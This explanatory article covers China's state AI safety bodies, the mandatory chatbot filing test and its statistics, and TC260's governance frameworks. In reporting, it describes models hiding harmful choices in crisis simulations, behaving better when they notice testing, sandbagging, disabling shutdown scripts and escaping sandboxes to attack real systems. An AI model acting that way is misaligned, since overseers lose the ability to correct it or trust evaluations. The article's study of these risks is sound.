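# Government-affiliated AI safety research in China: funding, ministries, state-backed laboratories and what they choose to test

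## The ministries, institutes and laboratories involved

Government-affiliated AI safety research in China is work by ministries, their institutes and state-backed laboratories on how AI models could cause harm and how to prevent it. A state-backed laboratory is one that central or local government founded or mainly funds, but that operates outside any ministry. Much of the research consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. The harms range from chatbot answers that Chinese law forbids to frontier risks, which are severe, large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models. Frontier risks include help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which a system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it.

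The largest Chinese institutions in this field are government bodies or depend on government backing, and none of them works mainly on safety, as the newsletter ChinaTalk observes. Nor has Beijing given any one agency the job of judging frontier risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, a 2026 analysis of both governments, calls the result an "expertise-authority gap": the people who know how to test models often cannot order anyone to do anything, and the people who can give orders lack the capacity to test. (Its diagnosis of Washington is much the same.)

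### Anquan: safety and security in one word

The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan* (安全), also means "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that it appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. The word carries political weight because Xi Jinping has made the balance between development and *anquan* one of his core messages. Some translators include both meanings, as the newsletter ChinAI does when it translates the title of one official study as "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report".

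The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so its use in a document doesn't show which risks are meant. The industry ministry's research institute published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, but that does not make it an early paper on loss of control. In February 2025 a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, placed AI risks under public security, alongside disaster prevention, food and drug safety and cybersecurity, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The same issue describes an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities. The essay counts developing more slowly than other countries among AI's risks to national security. An official promise to strengthen AI *anquan* could therefore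 be about leaked data, forbidden speech, a hacked server, a model that deceives its operators, or falling behind other countries. Many ministries are responsible for some form of *anquan*, so many can claim authority over AI.

### The ministries

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important regulator for a company releasing a chatbot. It governs online content, data security and algorithms. It also runs the filing system through which public generative AI services register and submit safety assessments, which is the main requirement for entering the market. CAC sits under the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body in which Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, holds a position. Zhuang Rongwen has led CAC since 2018 and is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Asia Society concludes that this ties AI regulation directly to the information control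 apparatus, and Zhuang's senior posts in both organizations support that conclusion.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes and regulates the technology industry. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees the ministry, which gives him influence over computing infrastructure, hardware standards and procurement rules for foreign AI chips. Safety is a small but growing part of the ministry's work. In December 2024 MIIT set up a committee on AI standards with a working group on safety and governance, and in April 2026 the ministry and nine other institutions issued final measures on AI ethics review, as Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* records.

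The Ministry of Science and Technology is responsible for research policy and research funding. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, directs the government's work in this area. The ministry has also represented China abroad on AI safety. One of its vice ministers led the Chinese delegation to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. In October 2026 the ministry joined the commerce ministry in proposing export controls on AI technology. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) analyses the proposal.

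Concordia AI describes the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) as more a macroeconomic planner than a regulator. Its AI work concerns data centres, investment and the supply of chips. The commission's annual work report of March 2025 was its first to mention integrating safety and ethics into AI research, and on the same occasion it announced a venture fund for AI and other new technologies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an NDRC official publicly confirmed government backing for CnAISDA, the network of existing institutions that China presents abroad as its AI safety institute. This is a small piece of evidence that Beijing does not assign economic planning and AI safety to separate offices.

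Two security ministries complete the list. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, enforces network security at companies through its Cybersecurity Protection Bureau. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and threats to the state. So far, their work on AI has mostly concerned cybersecurity. In March 2026, for example, the Ministry of State Security published a guide to OpenClaw, a popular AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's computer by itself). The guide, titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", warned that the agent could spread misinformation, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. American national laboratories have tested commercial models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024, but Asia Society sees no sign that China's civilian testers have a comparable arrangement with the Ministry of Public Security.

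### The institutes and laboratories

MIIT owns two of the institutes. One, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is a very large think tank and testing house that writes policy studies, helps run an industry alliance and evaluates products. Safety is one part of its work. CAICT has some influence over companies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed the alliance's voluntary safety commitments, and CAICT then asked them to report on their safety teams and test data.

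MIIT's other institute, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), provides research and technical services to government and has a military-industry arm. It describes itself as the lead coordinator of more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call it the most surprising member of CnAISDA because they found so little connection to AI in its record. They speculate that it may be there to argue for development against members more concerned with safety. But CCID does have a laboratory for evaluating AI chips and applications, which in March 2026 invited research proposals on detecting AI-generated content and on compliant uses of medical models, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center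 Inaugurated* (2026).

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, concentrates its AI safety work in its Institute of Automation. The institute founded a Beijing city laboratory with Peking University and Beijing Normal University to work on safe AI and "superalignment", the problem of keeping systems more intelligent than people in line with human aims. Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile* describes the laboratory's purpose as guiding superintelligence towards "harmonious coexistence with humanity". Superintelligence is a small part of the academy's wider research.

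Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the most safety work of any state-backed laboratory in China. Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled it on 11 July 2020 at a ceremony where companies and officials signed investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan, according to He's *China Daily* report, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (2020). LabIndex's *PJLab*, an unsigned directory entry, lists the city government, two Shanghai universities and the company SenseTime as its founders. In a recruitment profile, the laboratory calls itself a "national-level new-type research institute" and promises original research and an impact on industry, healthcare and education, but does not mention safety.

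The Shanghai AI Laboratory does a good deal of AI safety research. It has a programme on safe and trustworthy AI, and its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the working group on AI safety at TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The laboratory also builds and releases the InternLM family of language models. ChinaTalk credits it with about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier-safety research. This is the laboratory's share of the papers in the database, and the share of its own effort that goes to safety could be well above or below a tenth.

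The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), founded in 2018, is the capital's counterpart to Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer and colleagues class it as a government-backed research centre and list it, with CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the CnAISDA members that have done substantial work on safety evaluation. But BAAI also trains models, such as Emu3.5, to advance AI capabilities, and safety competes for resources with its other work. The US government has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. LabIndex dates the listing to March 2025. The listing makes it awkward for American testers to work with BAAI.

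Like the superalignment laboratory, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) exists mainly to work on safety. DigiChina dates its launch to September 2024 and Asia Society to February 2025. The earlier date must be right, because Zeng Yi signed *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (Zeng, 2024) as its director on 19 September 2024. Zeng is a professor at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and also directs the superalignment laboratory. Beijing-AISI lists risk monitoring, evaluations and safeguards as its work, and says it too is building models, which it calls "Safe AI Foundational Models".

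Asia Society places Beijing-AISI under the Academy of Sciences, perhaps because Zeng works there. Beijing Normal University, a partner of the institute, names a specific supervisor, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, which is the city's industry office. The safety institute therefore answers to officials whose main job is economic growth. This doesn't show that the bureau influences what the institute tests, since a supervising body may approve budgets and appointments without choosing tests. The link between safety work and economic development also appears at the district level. Beijing opened a testing centre for data and AI security at an industry conference in March 2026, with the stated purpose of supporting one district's plan for a pilot zone.

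### Three kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Some members of CnAISDA, for example, examine whether a model has the knowledge to advise a would-be poisoner on making dangerous chemicals.

Tendency evaluations test how a model behaves when nobody pushes it towards harm, which a test of its chemistry knowledge would not show. *Nuclear Deployed*, a 2025 paper with contributors from Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, tested language models as decision-makers in simulated crises such as wars and pandemics. Concordia AI reports that across 14,400 runs with 12 models, many models chose a harmful action on their own and then tried to hide it, and that the models that reasoned better often behaved worse. Models may behave differently in a real crisis.

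A safeguard evaluation tests whether a model's protections withstand attacks. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University built a detector that flags malicious prompts to models that handle both images and text. In their tests, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 80% to under 5%.

A tester can run the same safeguard evaluation with prompts about nerve agents or forbidden politics, and a Chinese institute could truthfully call either one an *anquan* test. It is a content-safety test when the prompts check whether answers avoid material that the law forbids or that officials consider harmful. A good score on one kind of test is also weak evidence of how a model would do on another. For example, a model that refuses every dangerous request may still have the dangerous knowledge, and anyone who can download and retrain it may be able to remove the refusals.

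### Four explanations of what gets tested

Why do these bodies test what they test? Observers and participants give four answers.

One explanation is that the state tests AI mainly to control content. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content, but also growing concern about loss of control. CAC's place in the chain of command is the best institutional evidence for this explanation. It fits MIIT and the laboratories less well, since they do not answer to CAC.

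In the foreword to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a study of AI safety governance, CAICT argues that industry can grow sustainably only when a "safety core" sits inside the "development flywheel". Ding Xuexiang made the same case at Davos in January 2025, when he said that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence without working brakes. On this view, testing exists so that companies can sell AI and customers can trust it. A benchmark that Chinese authorities began to build in 2026 fits this view rather well, because it covers faults that would put off a bank or a hospital. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that it deals with data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

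Some of the scientists involved would reject both accounts, or at least call them out of date. They say they test because they fear what advanced AI may do. Zeng called in 2024 for joint research on "potential catastrophic or existential risks". China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, in a commentary CAC published on its website, wrote that the core aim had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi speaking in July 2026 of the need to "forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute, campaigns for international limits on AI and was collecting encouraging statements, so its memo is not a fair sample of official opinion. Speeches also require little commitment, and money and staff going to tests that no customer wants would be stronger evidence of concern.

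The last explanation comes from ChinaTalk, which argues that the main bottleneck for Chinese AI safety "is not ideological but material". Drawing on time spent living in Beijing, the article reports that plenty of able graduates there would like to work on the subject full-time, but that nobody will employ them outside a few posts and an underfunded doctoral track. Testing is then limited to what existing funders have room for. Research on loss of control can go undone even if officials don't dislike it, because people with unfashionable questions have nowhere to pursue them.

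Each of the four accounts implies a different pattern of testing. If the state cares mainly about content, the compulsory tests should consist largely of questions about speech. If it mainly wants to help industry, there should be voluntary tests and certificates that help companies sell their products. If fear of frontier risks drives the testing, there should be tests for deception or weapons knowledge that no regulator requires, and more of them each year. The money explanation is the hardest to isolate because the state is usually the funder in China, so a missing test could mean either that officials did not want it or that nobody had funding for it. The most informative cases would be risks that officials have openly named but nobody tests for.

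## The tests a chatbot must pass before public release

China has one compulsory test for generative AI, which mostly covers what chatbots say. Its legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, issued in July 2023 by CAC and six other government bodies, including MIIT, the NDRC and the ministries of science and public security. CAC runs the procedure. According to *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, providers must protect data, respect "core socialist values" and avoid generating prohibited content. Any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise the population must also undergo an assessment and register.

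The condition about public opinion comes from older internet rules. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, finds the same wording in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the January 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people. Regulators apply the condition broadly, even to features that seem unlikely to aid social mobilisation. Apple had to register Apple Intelligence, which includes writing tools and image understanding, for iPhones and then again for tablets and laptops, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026), a bdnews24 report.

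### How a service gets onto the register

The provider first assembles lists of forbidden keywords and banks of test questions, tests its own model on the questions, and writes up the results. It then applies to the cyberspace regulator in its province or city. Issue 21 of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* notes that the application must include the keyword library and the evaluation datasets, so officials can see both the questions and the model's scores.

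The local office passes the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which completes the filing and publishes the result. After launch, the provider must display the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Apps that only call a model somebody else has already filed register with the local regulator alone. CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, sets out both routes.

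A service can't launch until its filing is complete, so the wait can matter commercially, and at least one city has tried to shorten it. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a brief news item on a Beijing government press conference, reports that the city's regulator now gives applicants one-on-one guidance and has cut the average time to two months. Officials at the event, which was about the digital economy, also claimed that Beijing leads the country with 216 filed models. The regulator therefore both screens companies and coaches them through the screening. That could produce better-prepared applications or more lenient reviews, and the press conference figures aren't enough to determine which.

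The Cybersecurity Law now mentions AI but adds nothing to this procedure. China revised the 2017 law for the first time on 28 October 2025, inserting a new Article 20 under which the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethics rules, strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight, and encourage the use of AI in managing cybersecurity. Issue 23 of *AI Safety in China* notes that the article is in the law's chapter on "support and promotion", which describes in general terms what the state will do. It places no new duty on developers, so a company could ignore frontier risks altogether without breaching it. The requirement to file a chatbot before launch comes from the 2023 measures.

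### Thirty-one risks

The measures give little detail on how to assess a model. That detail is in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which TC260 prepared and the standards authorities issued in April 2025. It took effect that November. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the full text in English. The standard grew out of a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an archived translation of that document, has the same basic structure, with requirements for training data, models and safety measures, and an assessment to check them.

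The standard is formally only "recommended", but Concordia AI's newsletter calls it a de facto requirement because the filing documents have to follow it. The 90% pass mark for a model's answers is in the main text, which gives it more weight than the sample sizes and refusal rates, which are in an appendix marked "for reference".

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern "core socialist values". They include inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful false information.
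- Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health.
- Five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and physical or mental health.
- Two apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical or financial information: grossly inaccurate answers, and answers too unreliable to help.

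Much of this list extends existing censorship rules to generative AI. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* analysed the 2024 draft and found that its prohibitions generally matched those in China's rules on online content, with some additions and omissions.

A provider's main question bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, and the provider must update it at least monthly. Each risk in the first two groups, socialist values and discrimination, needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other risks needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 400 questions on socialist values, 450 on discrimination and 280 on everything else. The provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. The provider must also keep a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries and update it weekly. The library needs at least 200 keywords for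 each risk in the socialist values group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination.

Two further banks contain at least 500 questions each. One contains questions that the model should refuse. The other contains questions that it should answer, covering China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health. Under the standard, a chatbot also fails if it refuses too many of these, so a company can't pass simply by making it go silent whenever a user mentions politics.

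| Check | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | Model refuses at least 95% |
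| Questions to answer | 300 questions | Model refuses no more than 5% |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The 90% mark is less lax than it looks. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that one ordinary answer in ten breaks the rules. The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's unprocessed output, so filters in the finished product may catch some of the bad answers.

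CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) describes these documents as reflecting the leadership's worry about output that the Party finds objectionable. The list of risks partly supports this, since it is roughly what one would expect if the state tests AI mainly to control content. But discrimination has a larger minimum quota than socialist values, and the concerns about privacy, copyright and bad medical advice would be familiar to EU regulators. The limit on refusals also helps companies, which want to sell chatbots that answer questions.

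The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An assessor could perhaps fit a recipe for a nerve agent under "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another", or under other content that the law prohibits, but the standard does not require a provider to include such a question. According to *AI Safety in China*, an early technical document referred to deception, self-replication and the ability to create malware or biological or chemical weapons. The drafters removed the reference from the draft standard and never restored it.

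Neither the standard nor the newsletter gives a reason. The drafters probably knew about frontier risks. Around forty organisations helped draft the text, including Fudan University, the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek. One drafter is named Yang Min, presumably the dean of computer science at Fudan, who led a 2025 study of models that behave better when they notice they are being tested. The drafters may have thought frontier risks belonged elsewhere, and TC260 has since addressed them in non-binding frameworks. Or the companies may have objected, or nobody could agree on a pass mark.

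### What a pass means

Suppose an assessor draws 1,000 questions and the model must answer at least 900 acceptably. If each answer independently has the same chance *p* of being acceptable, the number of acceptable answers follows a binomial distribution with mean 1,000*p* and standard deviation √(1,000*p*(1 − *p*)).

A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 92% averages 920 out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 8.6, so it reaches the required 900 about 99% of the time. A model with a true rate of 88% averages 880 and passes only about 3% of the time, and one at exactly 90% passes about half the time. A sample of 1,000 is therefore large enough to distinguish a model two points above the 90% threshold from one two points below it.

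The same sample is poor at finding rare dangers. If a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent once in every 1,000 prompts, the chance that a test of 1,000 questions misses the problem is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The assessor would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer, and about 300,000 if the answer comes up once in 100,000 prompts.

If the dangerous answer does appear, it counts as one of the 100 bad answers a model can give and still pass, the same as a rude remark about someone's home province. A regulator who noticed it might well hold up the application anyway, but the standard's rule for judging results doesn't require that.

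The standard calls for a check by hand and another by software, which helps a little. If the two used separate sets of 1,000 questions, the chance of missing the one-in-1,000 answer would fall to about 14%, provided that the keyword filter or classifier checking the second set recognised the answer as dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the provider wrote questions capable of bringing out the dangerous answer. If the provider did not, the chance of missing it would be higher.

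There is no separate pass mark for each risk, so a model can pass while failing every question on one of them. Suppose a provider includes only the minimum of 50 questions on subversion in a bank of 2,000. A draw of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and a model that got all 25 wrong but answered everything else perfectly would score 97.5%. The bank of questions that the model should refuse doesn't reliably catch the problem either. If 20 of its 500 questions were on subversion, a draw of 300 would contain about 12, and a model that answered all 12 but refused the other 288 would have a refusal rate of 96%, just above the pass mark. No Chinese company would knowingly submit such a model, and it is hard to believe that CAC would accept it. But a formal test that can miss a complete failure on the state's most sensitive subject would not reliably catch one on biological weapons, even if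 TC260 added them to the list as a thirty-second risk.

The test measures whether a model usually stays within the rules when someone asks it provocative questions. It gives officials very little evidence about whether the model could do severe harm in the rare cases when it fails.

Even the average is less reliable because providers write their own questions and because the standard suggests using a bank of risk questions to improve the model and then testing it again. The standard does not call for a set of questions that developers keep out of training. Monthly updates make the answers harder to memorise, but a high score could still reflect practice on very similar questions. The Fudan study also found that more capable models were more prone to behaving well under observation, and a long run of blatantly provocative questions is surely one of the easier tests for them to recognise.

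### Who has to take it

The test's greatest strength is its reach. CAICT's certificates are voluntary, but a company can't lawfully offer a chatbot to the Chinese public without filing. The test applies to small firms and Apple as well as DeepSeek. Because it comes before release, a regulator can stop a product without taking it away from millions of users. Providers also need a procedure for repeating the assessment after important updates.

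The register has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China counted 1,245 such services, plus 955 locally registered apps and functions that use a filed model. ABC Color cautions that these totals are not counts of models or companies, but the system does handle many applications, with 133 new filings and 224 new registrations in September and October 2026.

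CAC's notice lists only successes and omits the number of applicants who failed, withdrew or had to retrain their models and try again. Without that number, nobody outside the system can work out how demanding the test is. The 1,245 registered services could equally have passed a strict test that companies prepare for carefully or one that almost everybody passes.

Enforcement figures suggest that regulators apply the rule but that compliance is far from complete. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of the year 2025, describes a national campaign against the misuse of AI whose first phase targeted unfiled models. It finds that local penalties were mainly for content safety violations and failure to file. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai's regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with virtual characters, because the characters had produced vulgar content.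 Merits & Tree, another Chinese law firm, reports that the first phase of a similar campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products, over six times the number of entries on both registers combined. The comparison is rough because some of those products may have been on the registers and broken other rules, but a good deal of public AI in China evidently reaches users without passing any test.

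Other models are legally exempt from the test. Chinese legal scholars, writing in *Science* with colleagues from Alibaba and DeepSeek, explain that the country's rules apply to providers of AI services and exempt research and the open release of models. Their article, summarised in *AI Safety in China*, also recommends "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because someone could misuse an open one to cause extreme harm. A laboratory can therefore publish a model for anyone to download without filing it, and can run a more powerful one internally indefinitely. These exemptions hardly matter for content control, since the rules apply once a chatbot is offered to the public. They matter more for frontier risks, because a model could help a poisoner or escape its operators' control without ever becoming a public service in China.

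It is harder to establish whether developers have built their safety teams around the test. The standard requires them to update the keywords every week and the questions every month, to have different people label the training data and check the labels, and to employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. These are jobs for a content-moderation department, and a company with a small safety budget would have good reason to fill them before hiring anyone to study deception. But the standard doesn't show whom companies actually employ, and CSET doubts how closely developers will follow the standards while they are racing to release new models. Job advertisements and staffing figures from a few large developers would be much better evidence.

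## What standards and policy documents ask evaluators to measure

TC260 left biological weapons and loss of control out of the chatbot standard, but it had named both in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures with no legal force. The committee published the framework in September 2024, seven months before the standard came out, and followed it with a second version in September 2025 and a third in September 2026. In the first version, TC260 said it could not rule out loss of control. By the third, it was illustrating the risk with incidents from recent tests, though official methods for measuring it have advanced much less.

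### Three versions of the framework

TC260 released version 1.0 at a cybersecurity forum run by CAC, as *AI Safety in China* reported at the time. The committee wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, replicate, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters reporting, calls this the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese safety framework. Version 1.0 also covered the risk that AI could give malicious actors knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a 2025 newsletter analysis, likens the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual.

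Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer consider it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and alter. They also consider it perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI models learn information useful for weapons during training. TC260 made the loss-of-control scenario more specific by adding a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and adopted "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a principle.

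The countermeasures in 2.0 are mostly safeguards for developers to build. Developers should keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training data, and install circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. For open models, TC260 says only that developers should do more to assess how flaws spread from a base model to its descendants, a recommendation Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Evaluators could use these countermeasures to learn what worried the drafters, but not which questions to ask a model or what score would be safe.

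TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes boxed accounts of past incidents. Some models refused an order to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue a task. Others detected that they were under evaluation and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Still others broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 attributes the accounts to industry reports and names no company, but the last resembles the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models.

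The drafters, whose committee wrote the chatbot test, conclude that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluation.

TC260 now gives agents and robots their own headings. For agents, it lists misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. Another heading covers cyberattacks, including attacks an agent starts on its own initiative while pursuing a legitimate goal. The preface adds that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its development outruns their ability to predict and control it.

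But TC260's framework uses *anquan* in its broadest sense. It counts export controls by "certain countries", which could cut off chips and software, among AI's inherent safety risks, although no test of a model could find this risk. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, notes that the framework also covers threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare", the loss of cultural diversity and strain on carbon targets.

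| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent and application risks | Adds "derivative" risks to society and the environment | Keeps the three classes |
| Prominent subjects | Weapons knowledge, AI that seeks power | Open models, jobs, a sudden leap in intelligence | Agents, robots, autonomous cyberattacks, models that deceive testers |
| Grading | The idea only | Five levels | Five levels, with detailed rules for each sector to follow |
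| Guidelines | By role, such as developer or user | By stage of a system's life | By stage, with an appendix on agents |
| Evaluation | General advice | A call for an "AI safety assessment system" | Continuous testing, with checks by companies, third parties and regulators |

Sources disagree about the first row. Geopolitechs counts three classes of risk already in version 1.0, while SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European standards project in China, lists two. SESEC is probably right, because the law scholar Wen Yuheng gave the same account in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview. TC260 now puts AI that escapes human control in the third class.

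### How the frameworks grade risk

Since version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 has graded risk by three main factors: where people use a system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. The five levels run from "low" to "extremely serious". TC260 leaves each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme, so health and banking regulators could set different thresholds.

The scheme works best for products. An assessor can look up the setting in which a hospital's diagnostic model is used and how many users it has. A powerful model that is still inside a laboratory has no such setting or users, so its assessment depends almost entirely on "level of intelligence". That factor doesn't measure danger, since two equally intelligent models could differ greatly in how much they know about pathogens or how readily they deceive their operators.

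### What 3.0 asks of evaluators

Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, told state television that testing should continue throughout a system's life and change as the technology does. Under the arrangement he described, companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators re-check them and carry out spot checks (CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

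In the same report Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's data and technology centre, said that compliance testing still needed work and that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names both men's institutions among the drafters, so the framework's own drafters are close to admitting that some of the tests it depends on aren't yet done regularly. These are ordinary tests, and if evaluators can't yet routinely check a software component for a backdoor, they are unlikely to have a routine check for a model that hides its abilities.

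TC260 also asks developers to validate safety during training. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, points out in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that this is guidance and gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to ongoing access while a model is in training. Regulators do have some power at that stage, because the 2023 measures on generative AI let them inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service. They can use this to look for unlawful material in the data, but it is a poor way to find out what a partly trained model can do.

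### The working group and its priorities

On 20 March 2026 TC260 gave AI safety its own working group, WG9. Until then a group that also dealt with quantum computing and other new technologies had done most of this work. Concordia AI, which has since joined WG9 and is therefore not a detached observer, lists the leaders:

- Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory is the chair.
- Zhang Zhen comes from CNCERT, the national emergency response team for cybersecurity.
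- Wei Kai comes from CAICT.
- Sheng Xiaobao comes from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security.
- Hou Yuanwei comes from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

Zhou's laboratory has written its own framework for frontier risks. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's evaluation results. His four vice-chairs come from bodies concerned with network security, policing and the technology industry. CNCERT also organised the drafting of version 2.0, which has passages on weapons and loss of control, so a background in cybersecurity evidently doesn't rule out an interest in frontier risks.

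Four days after that meeting, TC260 published its six priorities for 2026: the classification and grading of AI applications, the maturity of organisations' AI security, services that imitate human interaction, agent safety, safety guardrails, and data security with personal information. The list does not mention weapons knowledge or loss of control. Drafters could include tests for both under "agent safety" and "safety guardrails", but they could also complete all six items without writing any such tests.

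### From proposal to obligation

Putting a framework into practice takes a long time. In January 2025, four months after releasing version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 drafted a "standards system", a plan of the standards that would put it into practice. The committee then looks for organisations to write each standard. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, for example, it invited applications to draft one on grading risks, and the subject was still on the priority list more than six months later.

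The companies that will use the standards help to write them. A TC260 draft practice guide on the security of AI applications, released for comment by the committee's secretariat in January 2026, names Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group among its drafters. Two large state banks, CNCERT, and data centres that serve the health and education authorities also took part. Practice guides are less formal than national standards. They give advice on current problems, and the secretariat can issue them itself. Banks and cloud companies know a lot about how AI fails in use, so they probably make the advice more practical, but they have much less reason to press for a test of whether a model would help a stranger make a pathogen.

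China's national standards are either recommended (prefix GB/T) or mandatory (prefix GB). Under the Standardization Law, nobody may sell a product or provide a service that fails a mandatory standard. A recommended standard can become compulsory in practice if a regulator builds it into a procedure, as CAC did with the chatbot test. For that test, 21 months passed between the first technical document and the standard taking effect.

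Regulators can weaken or strengthen a draft before finalizing it. When CAC and four other agencies finished their regulation on AI companions in April 2026, they replaced a requirement that a human take over the conversation in emergencies, such as talk of suicide, with a vaguer duty to intervene. They also banned virtual partners for minors. Concordia AI had expected them to remove requirements that industry would struggle to meet at scale. A draft that requires demanding tests of frontier models could face the same objection.

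### Agents

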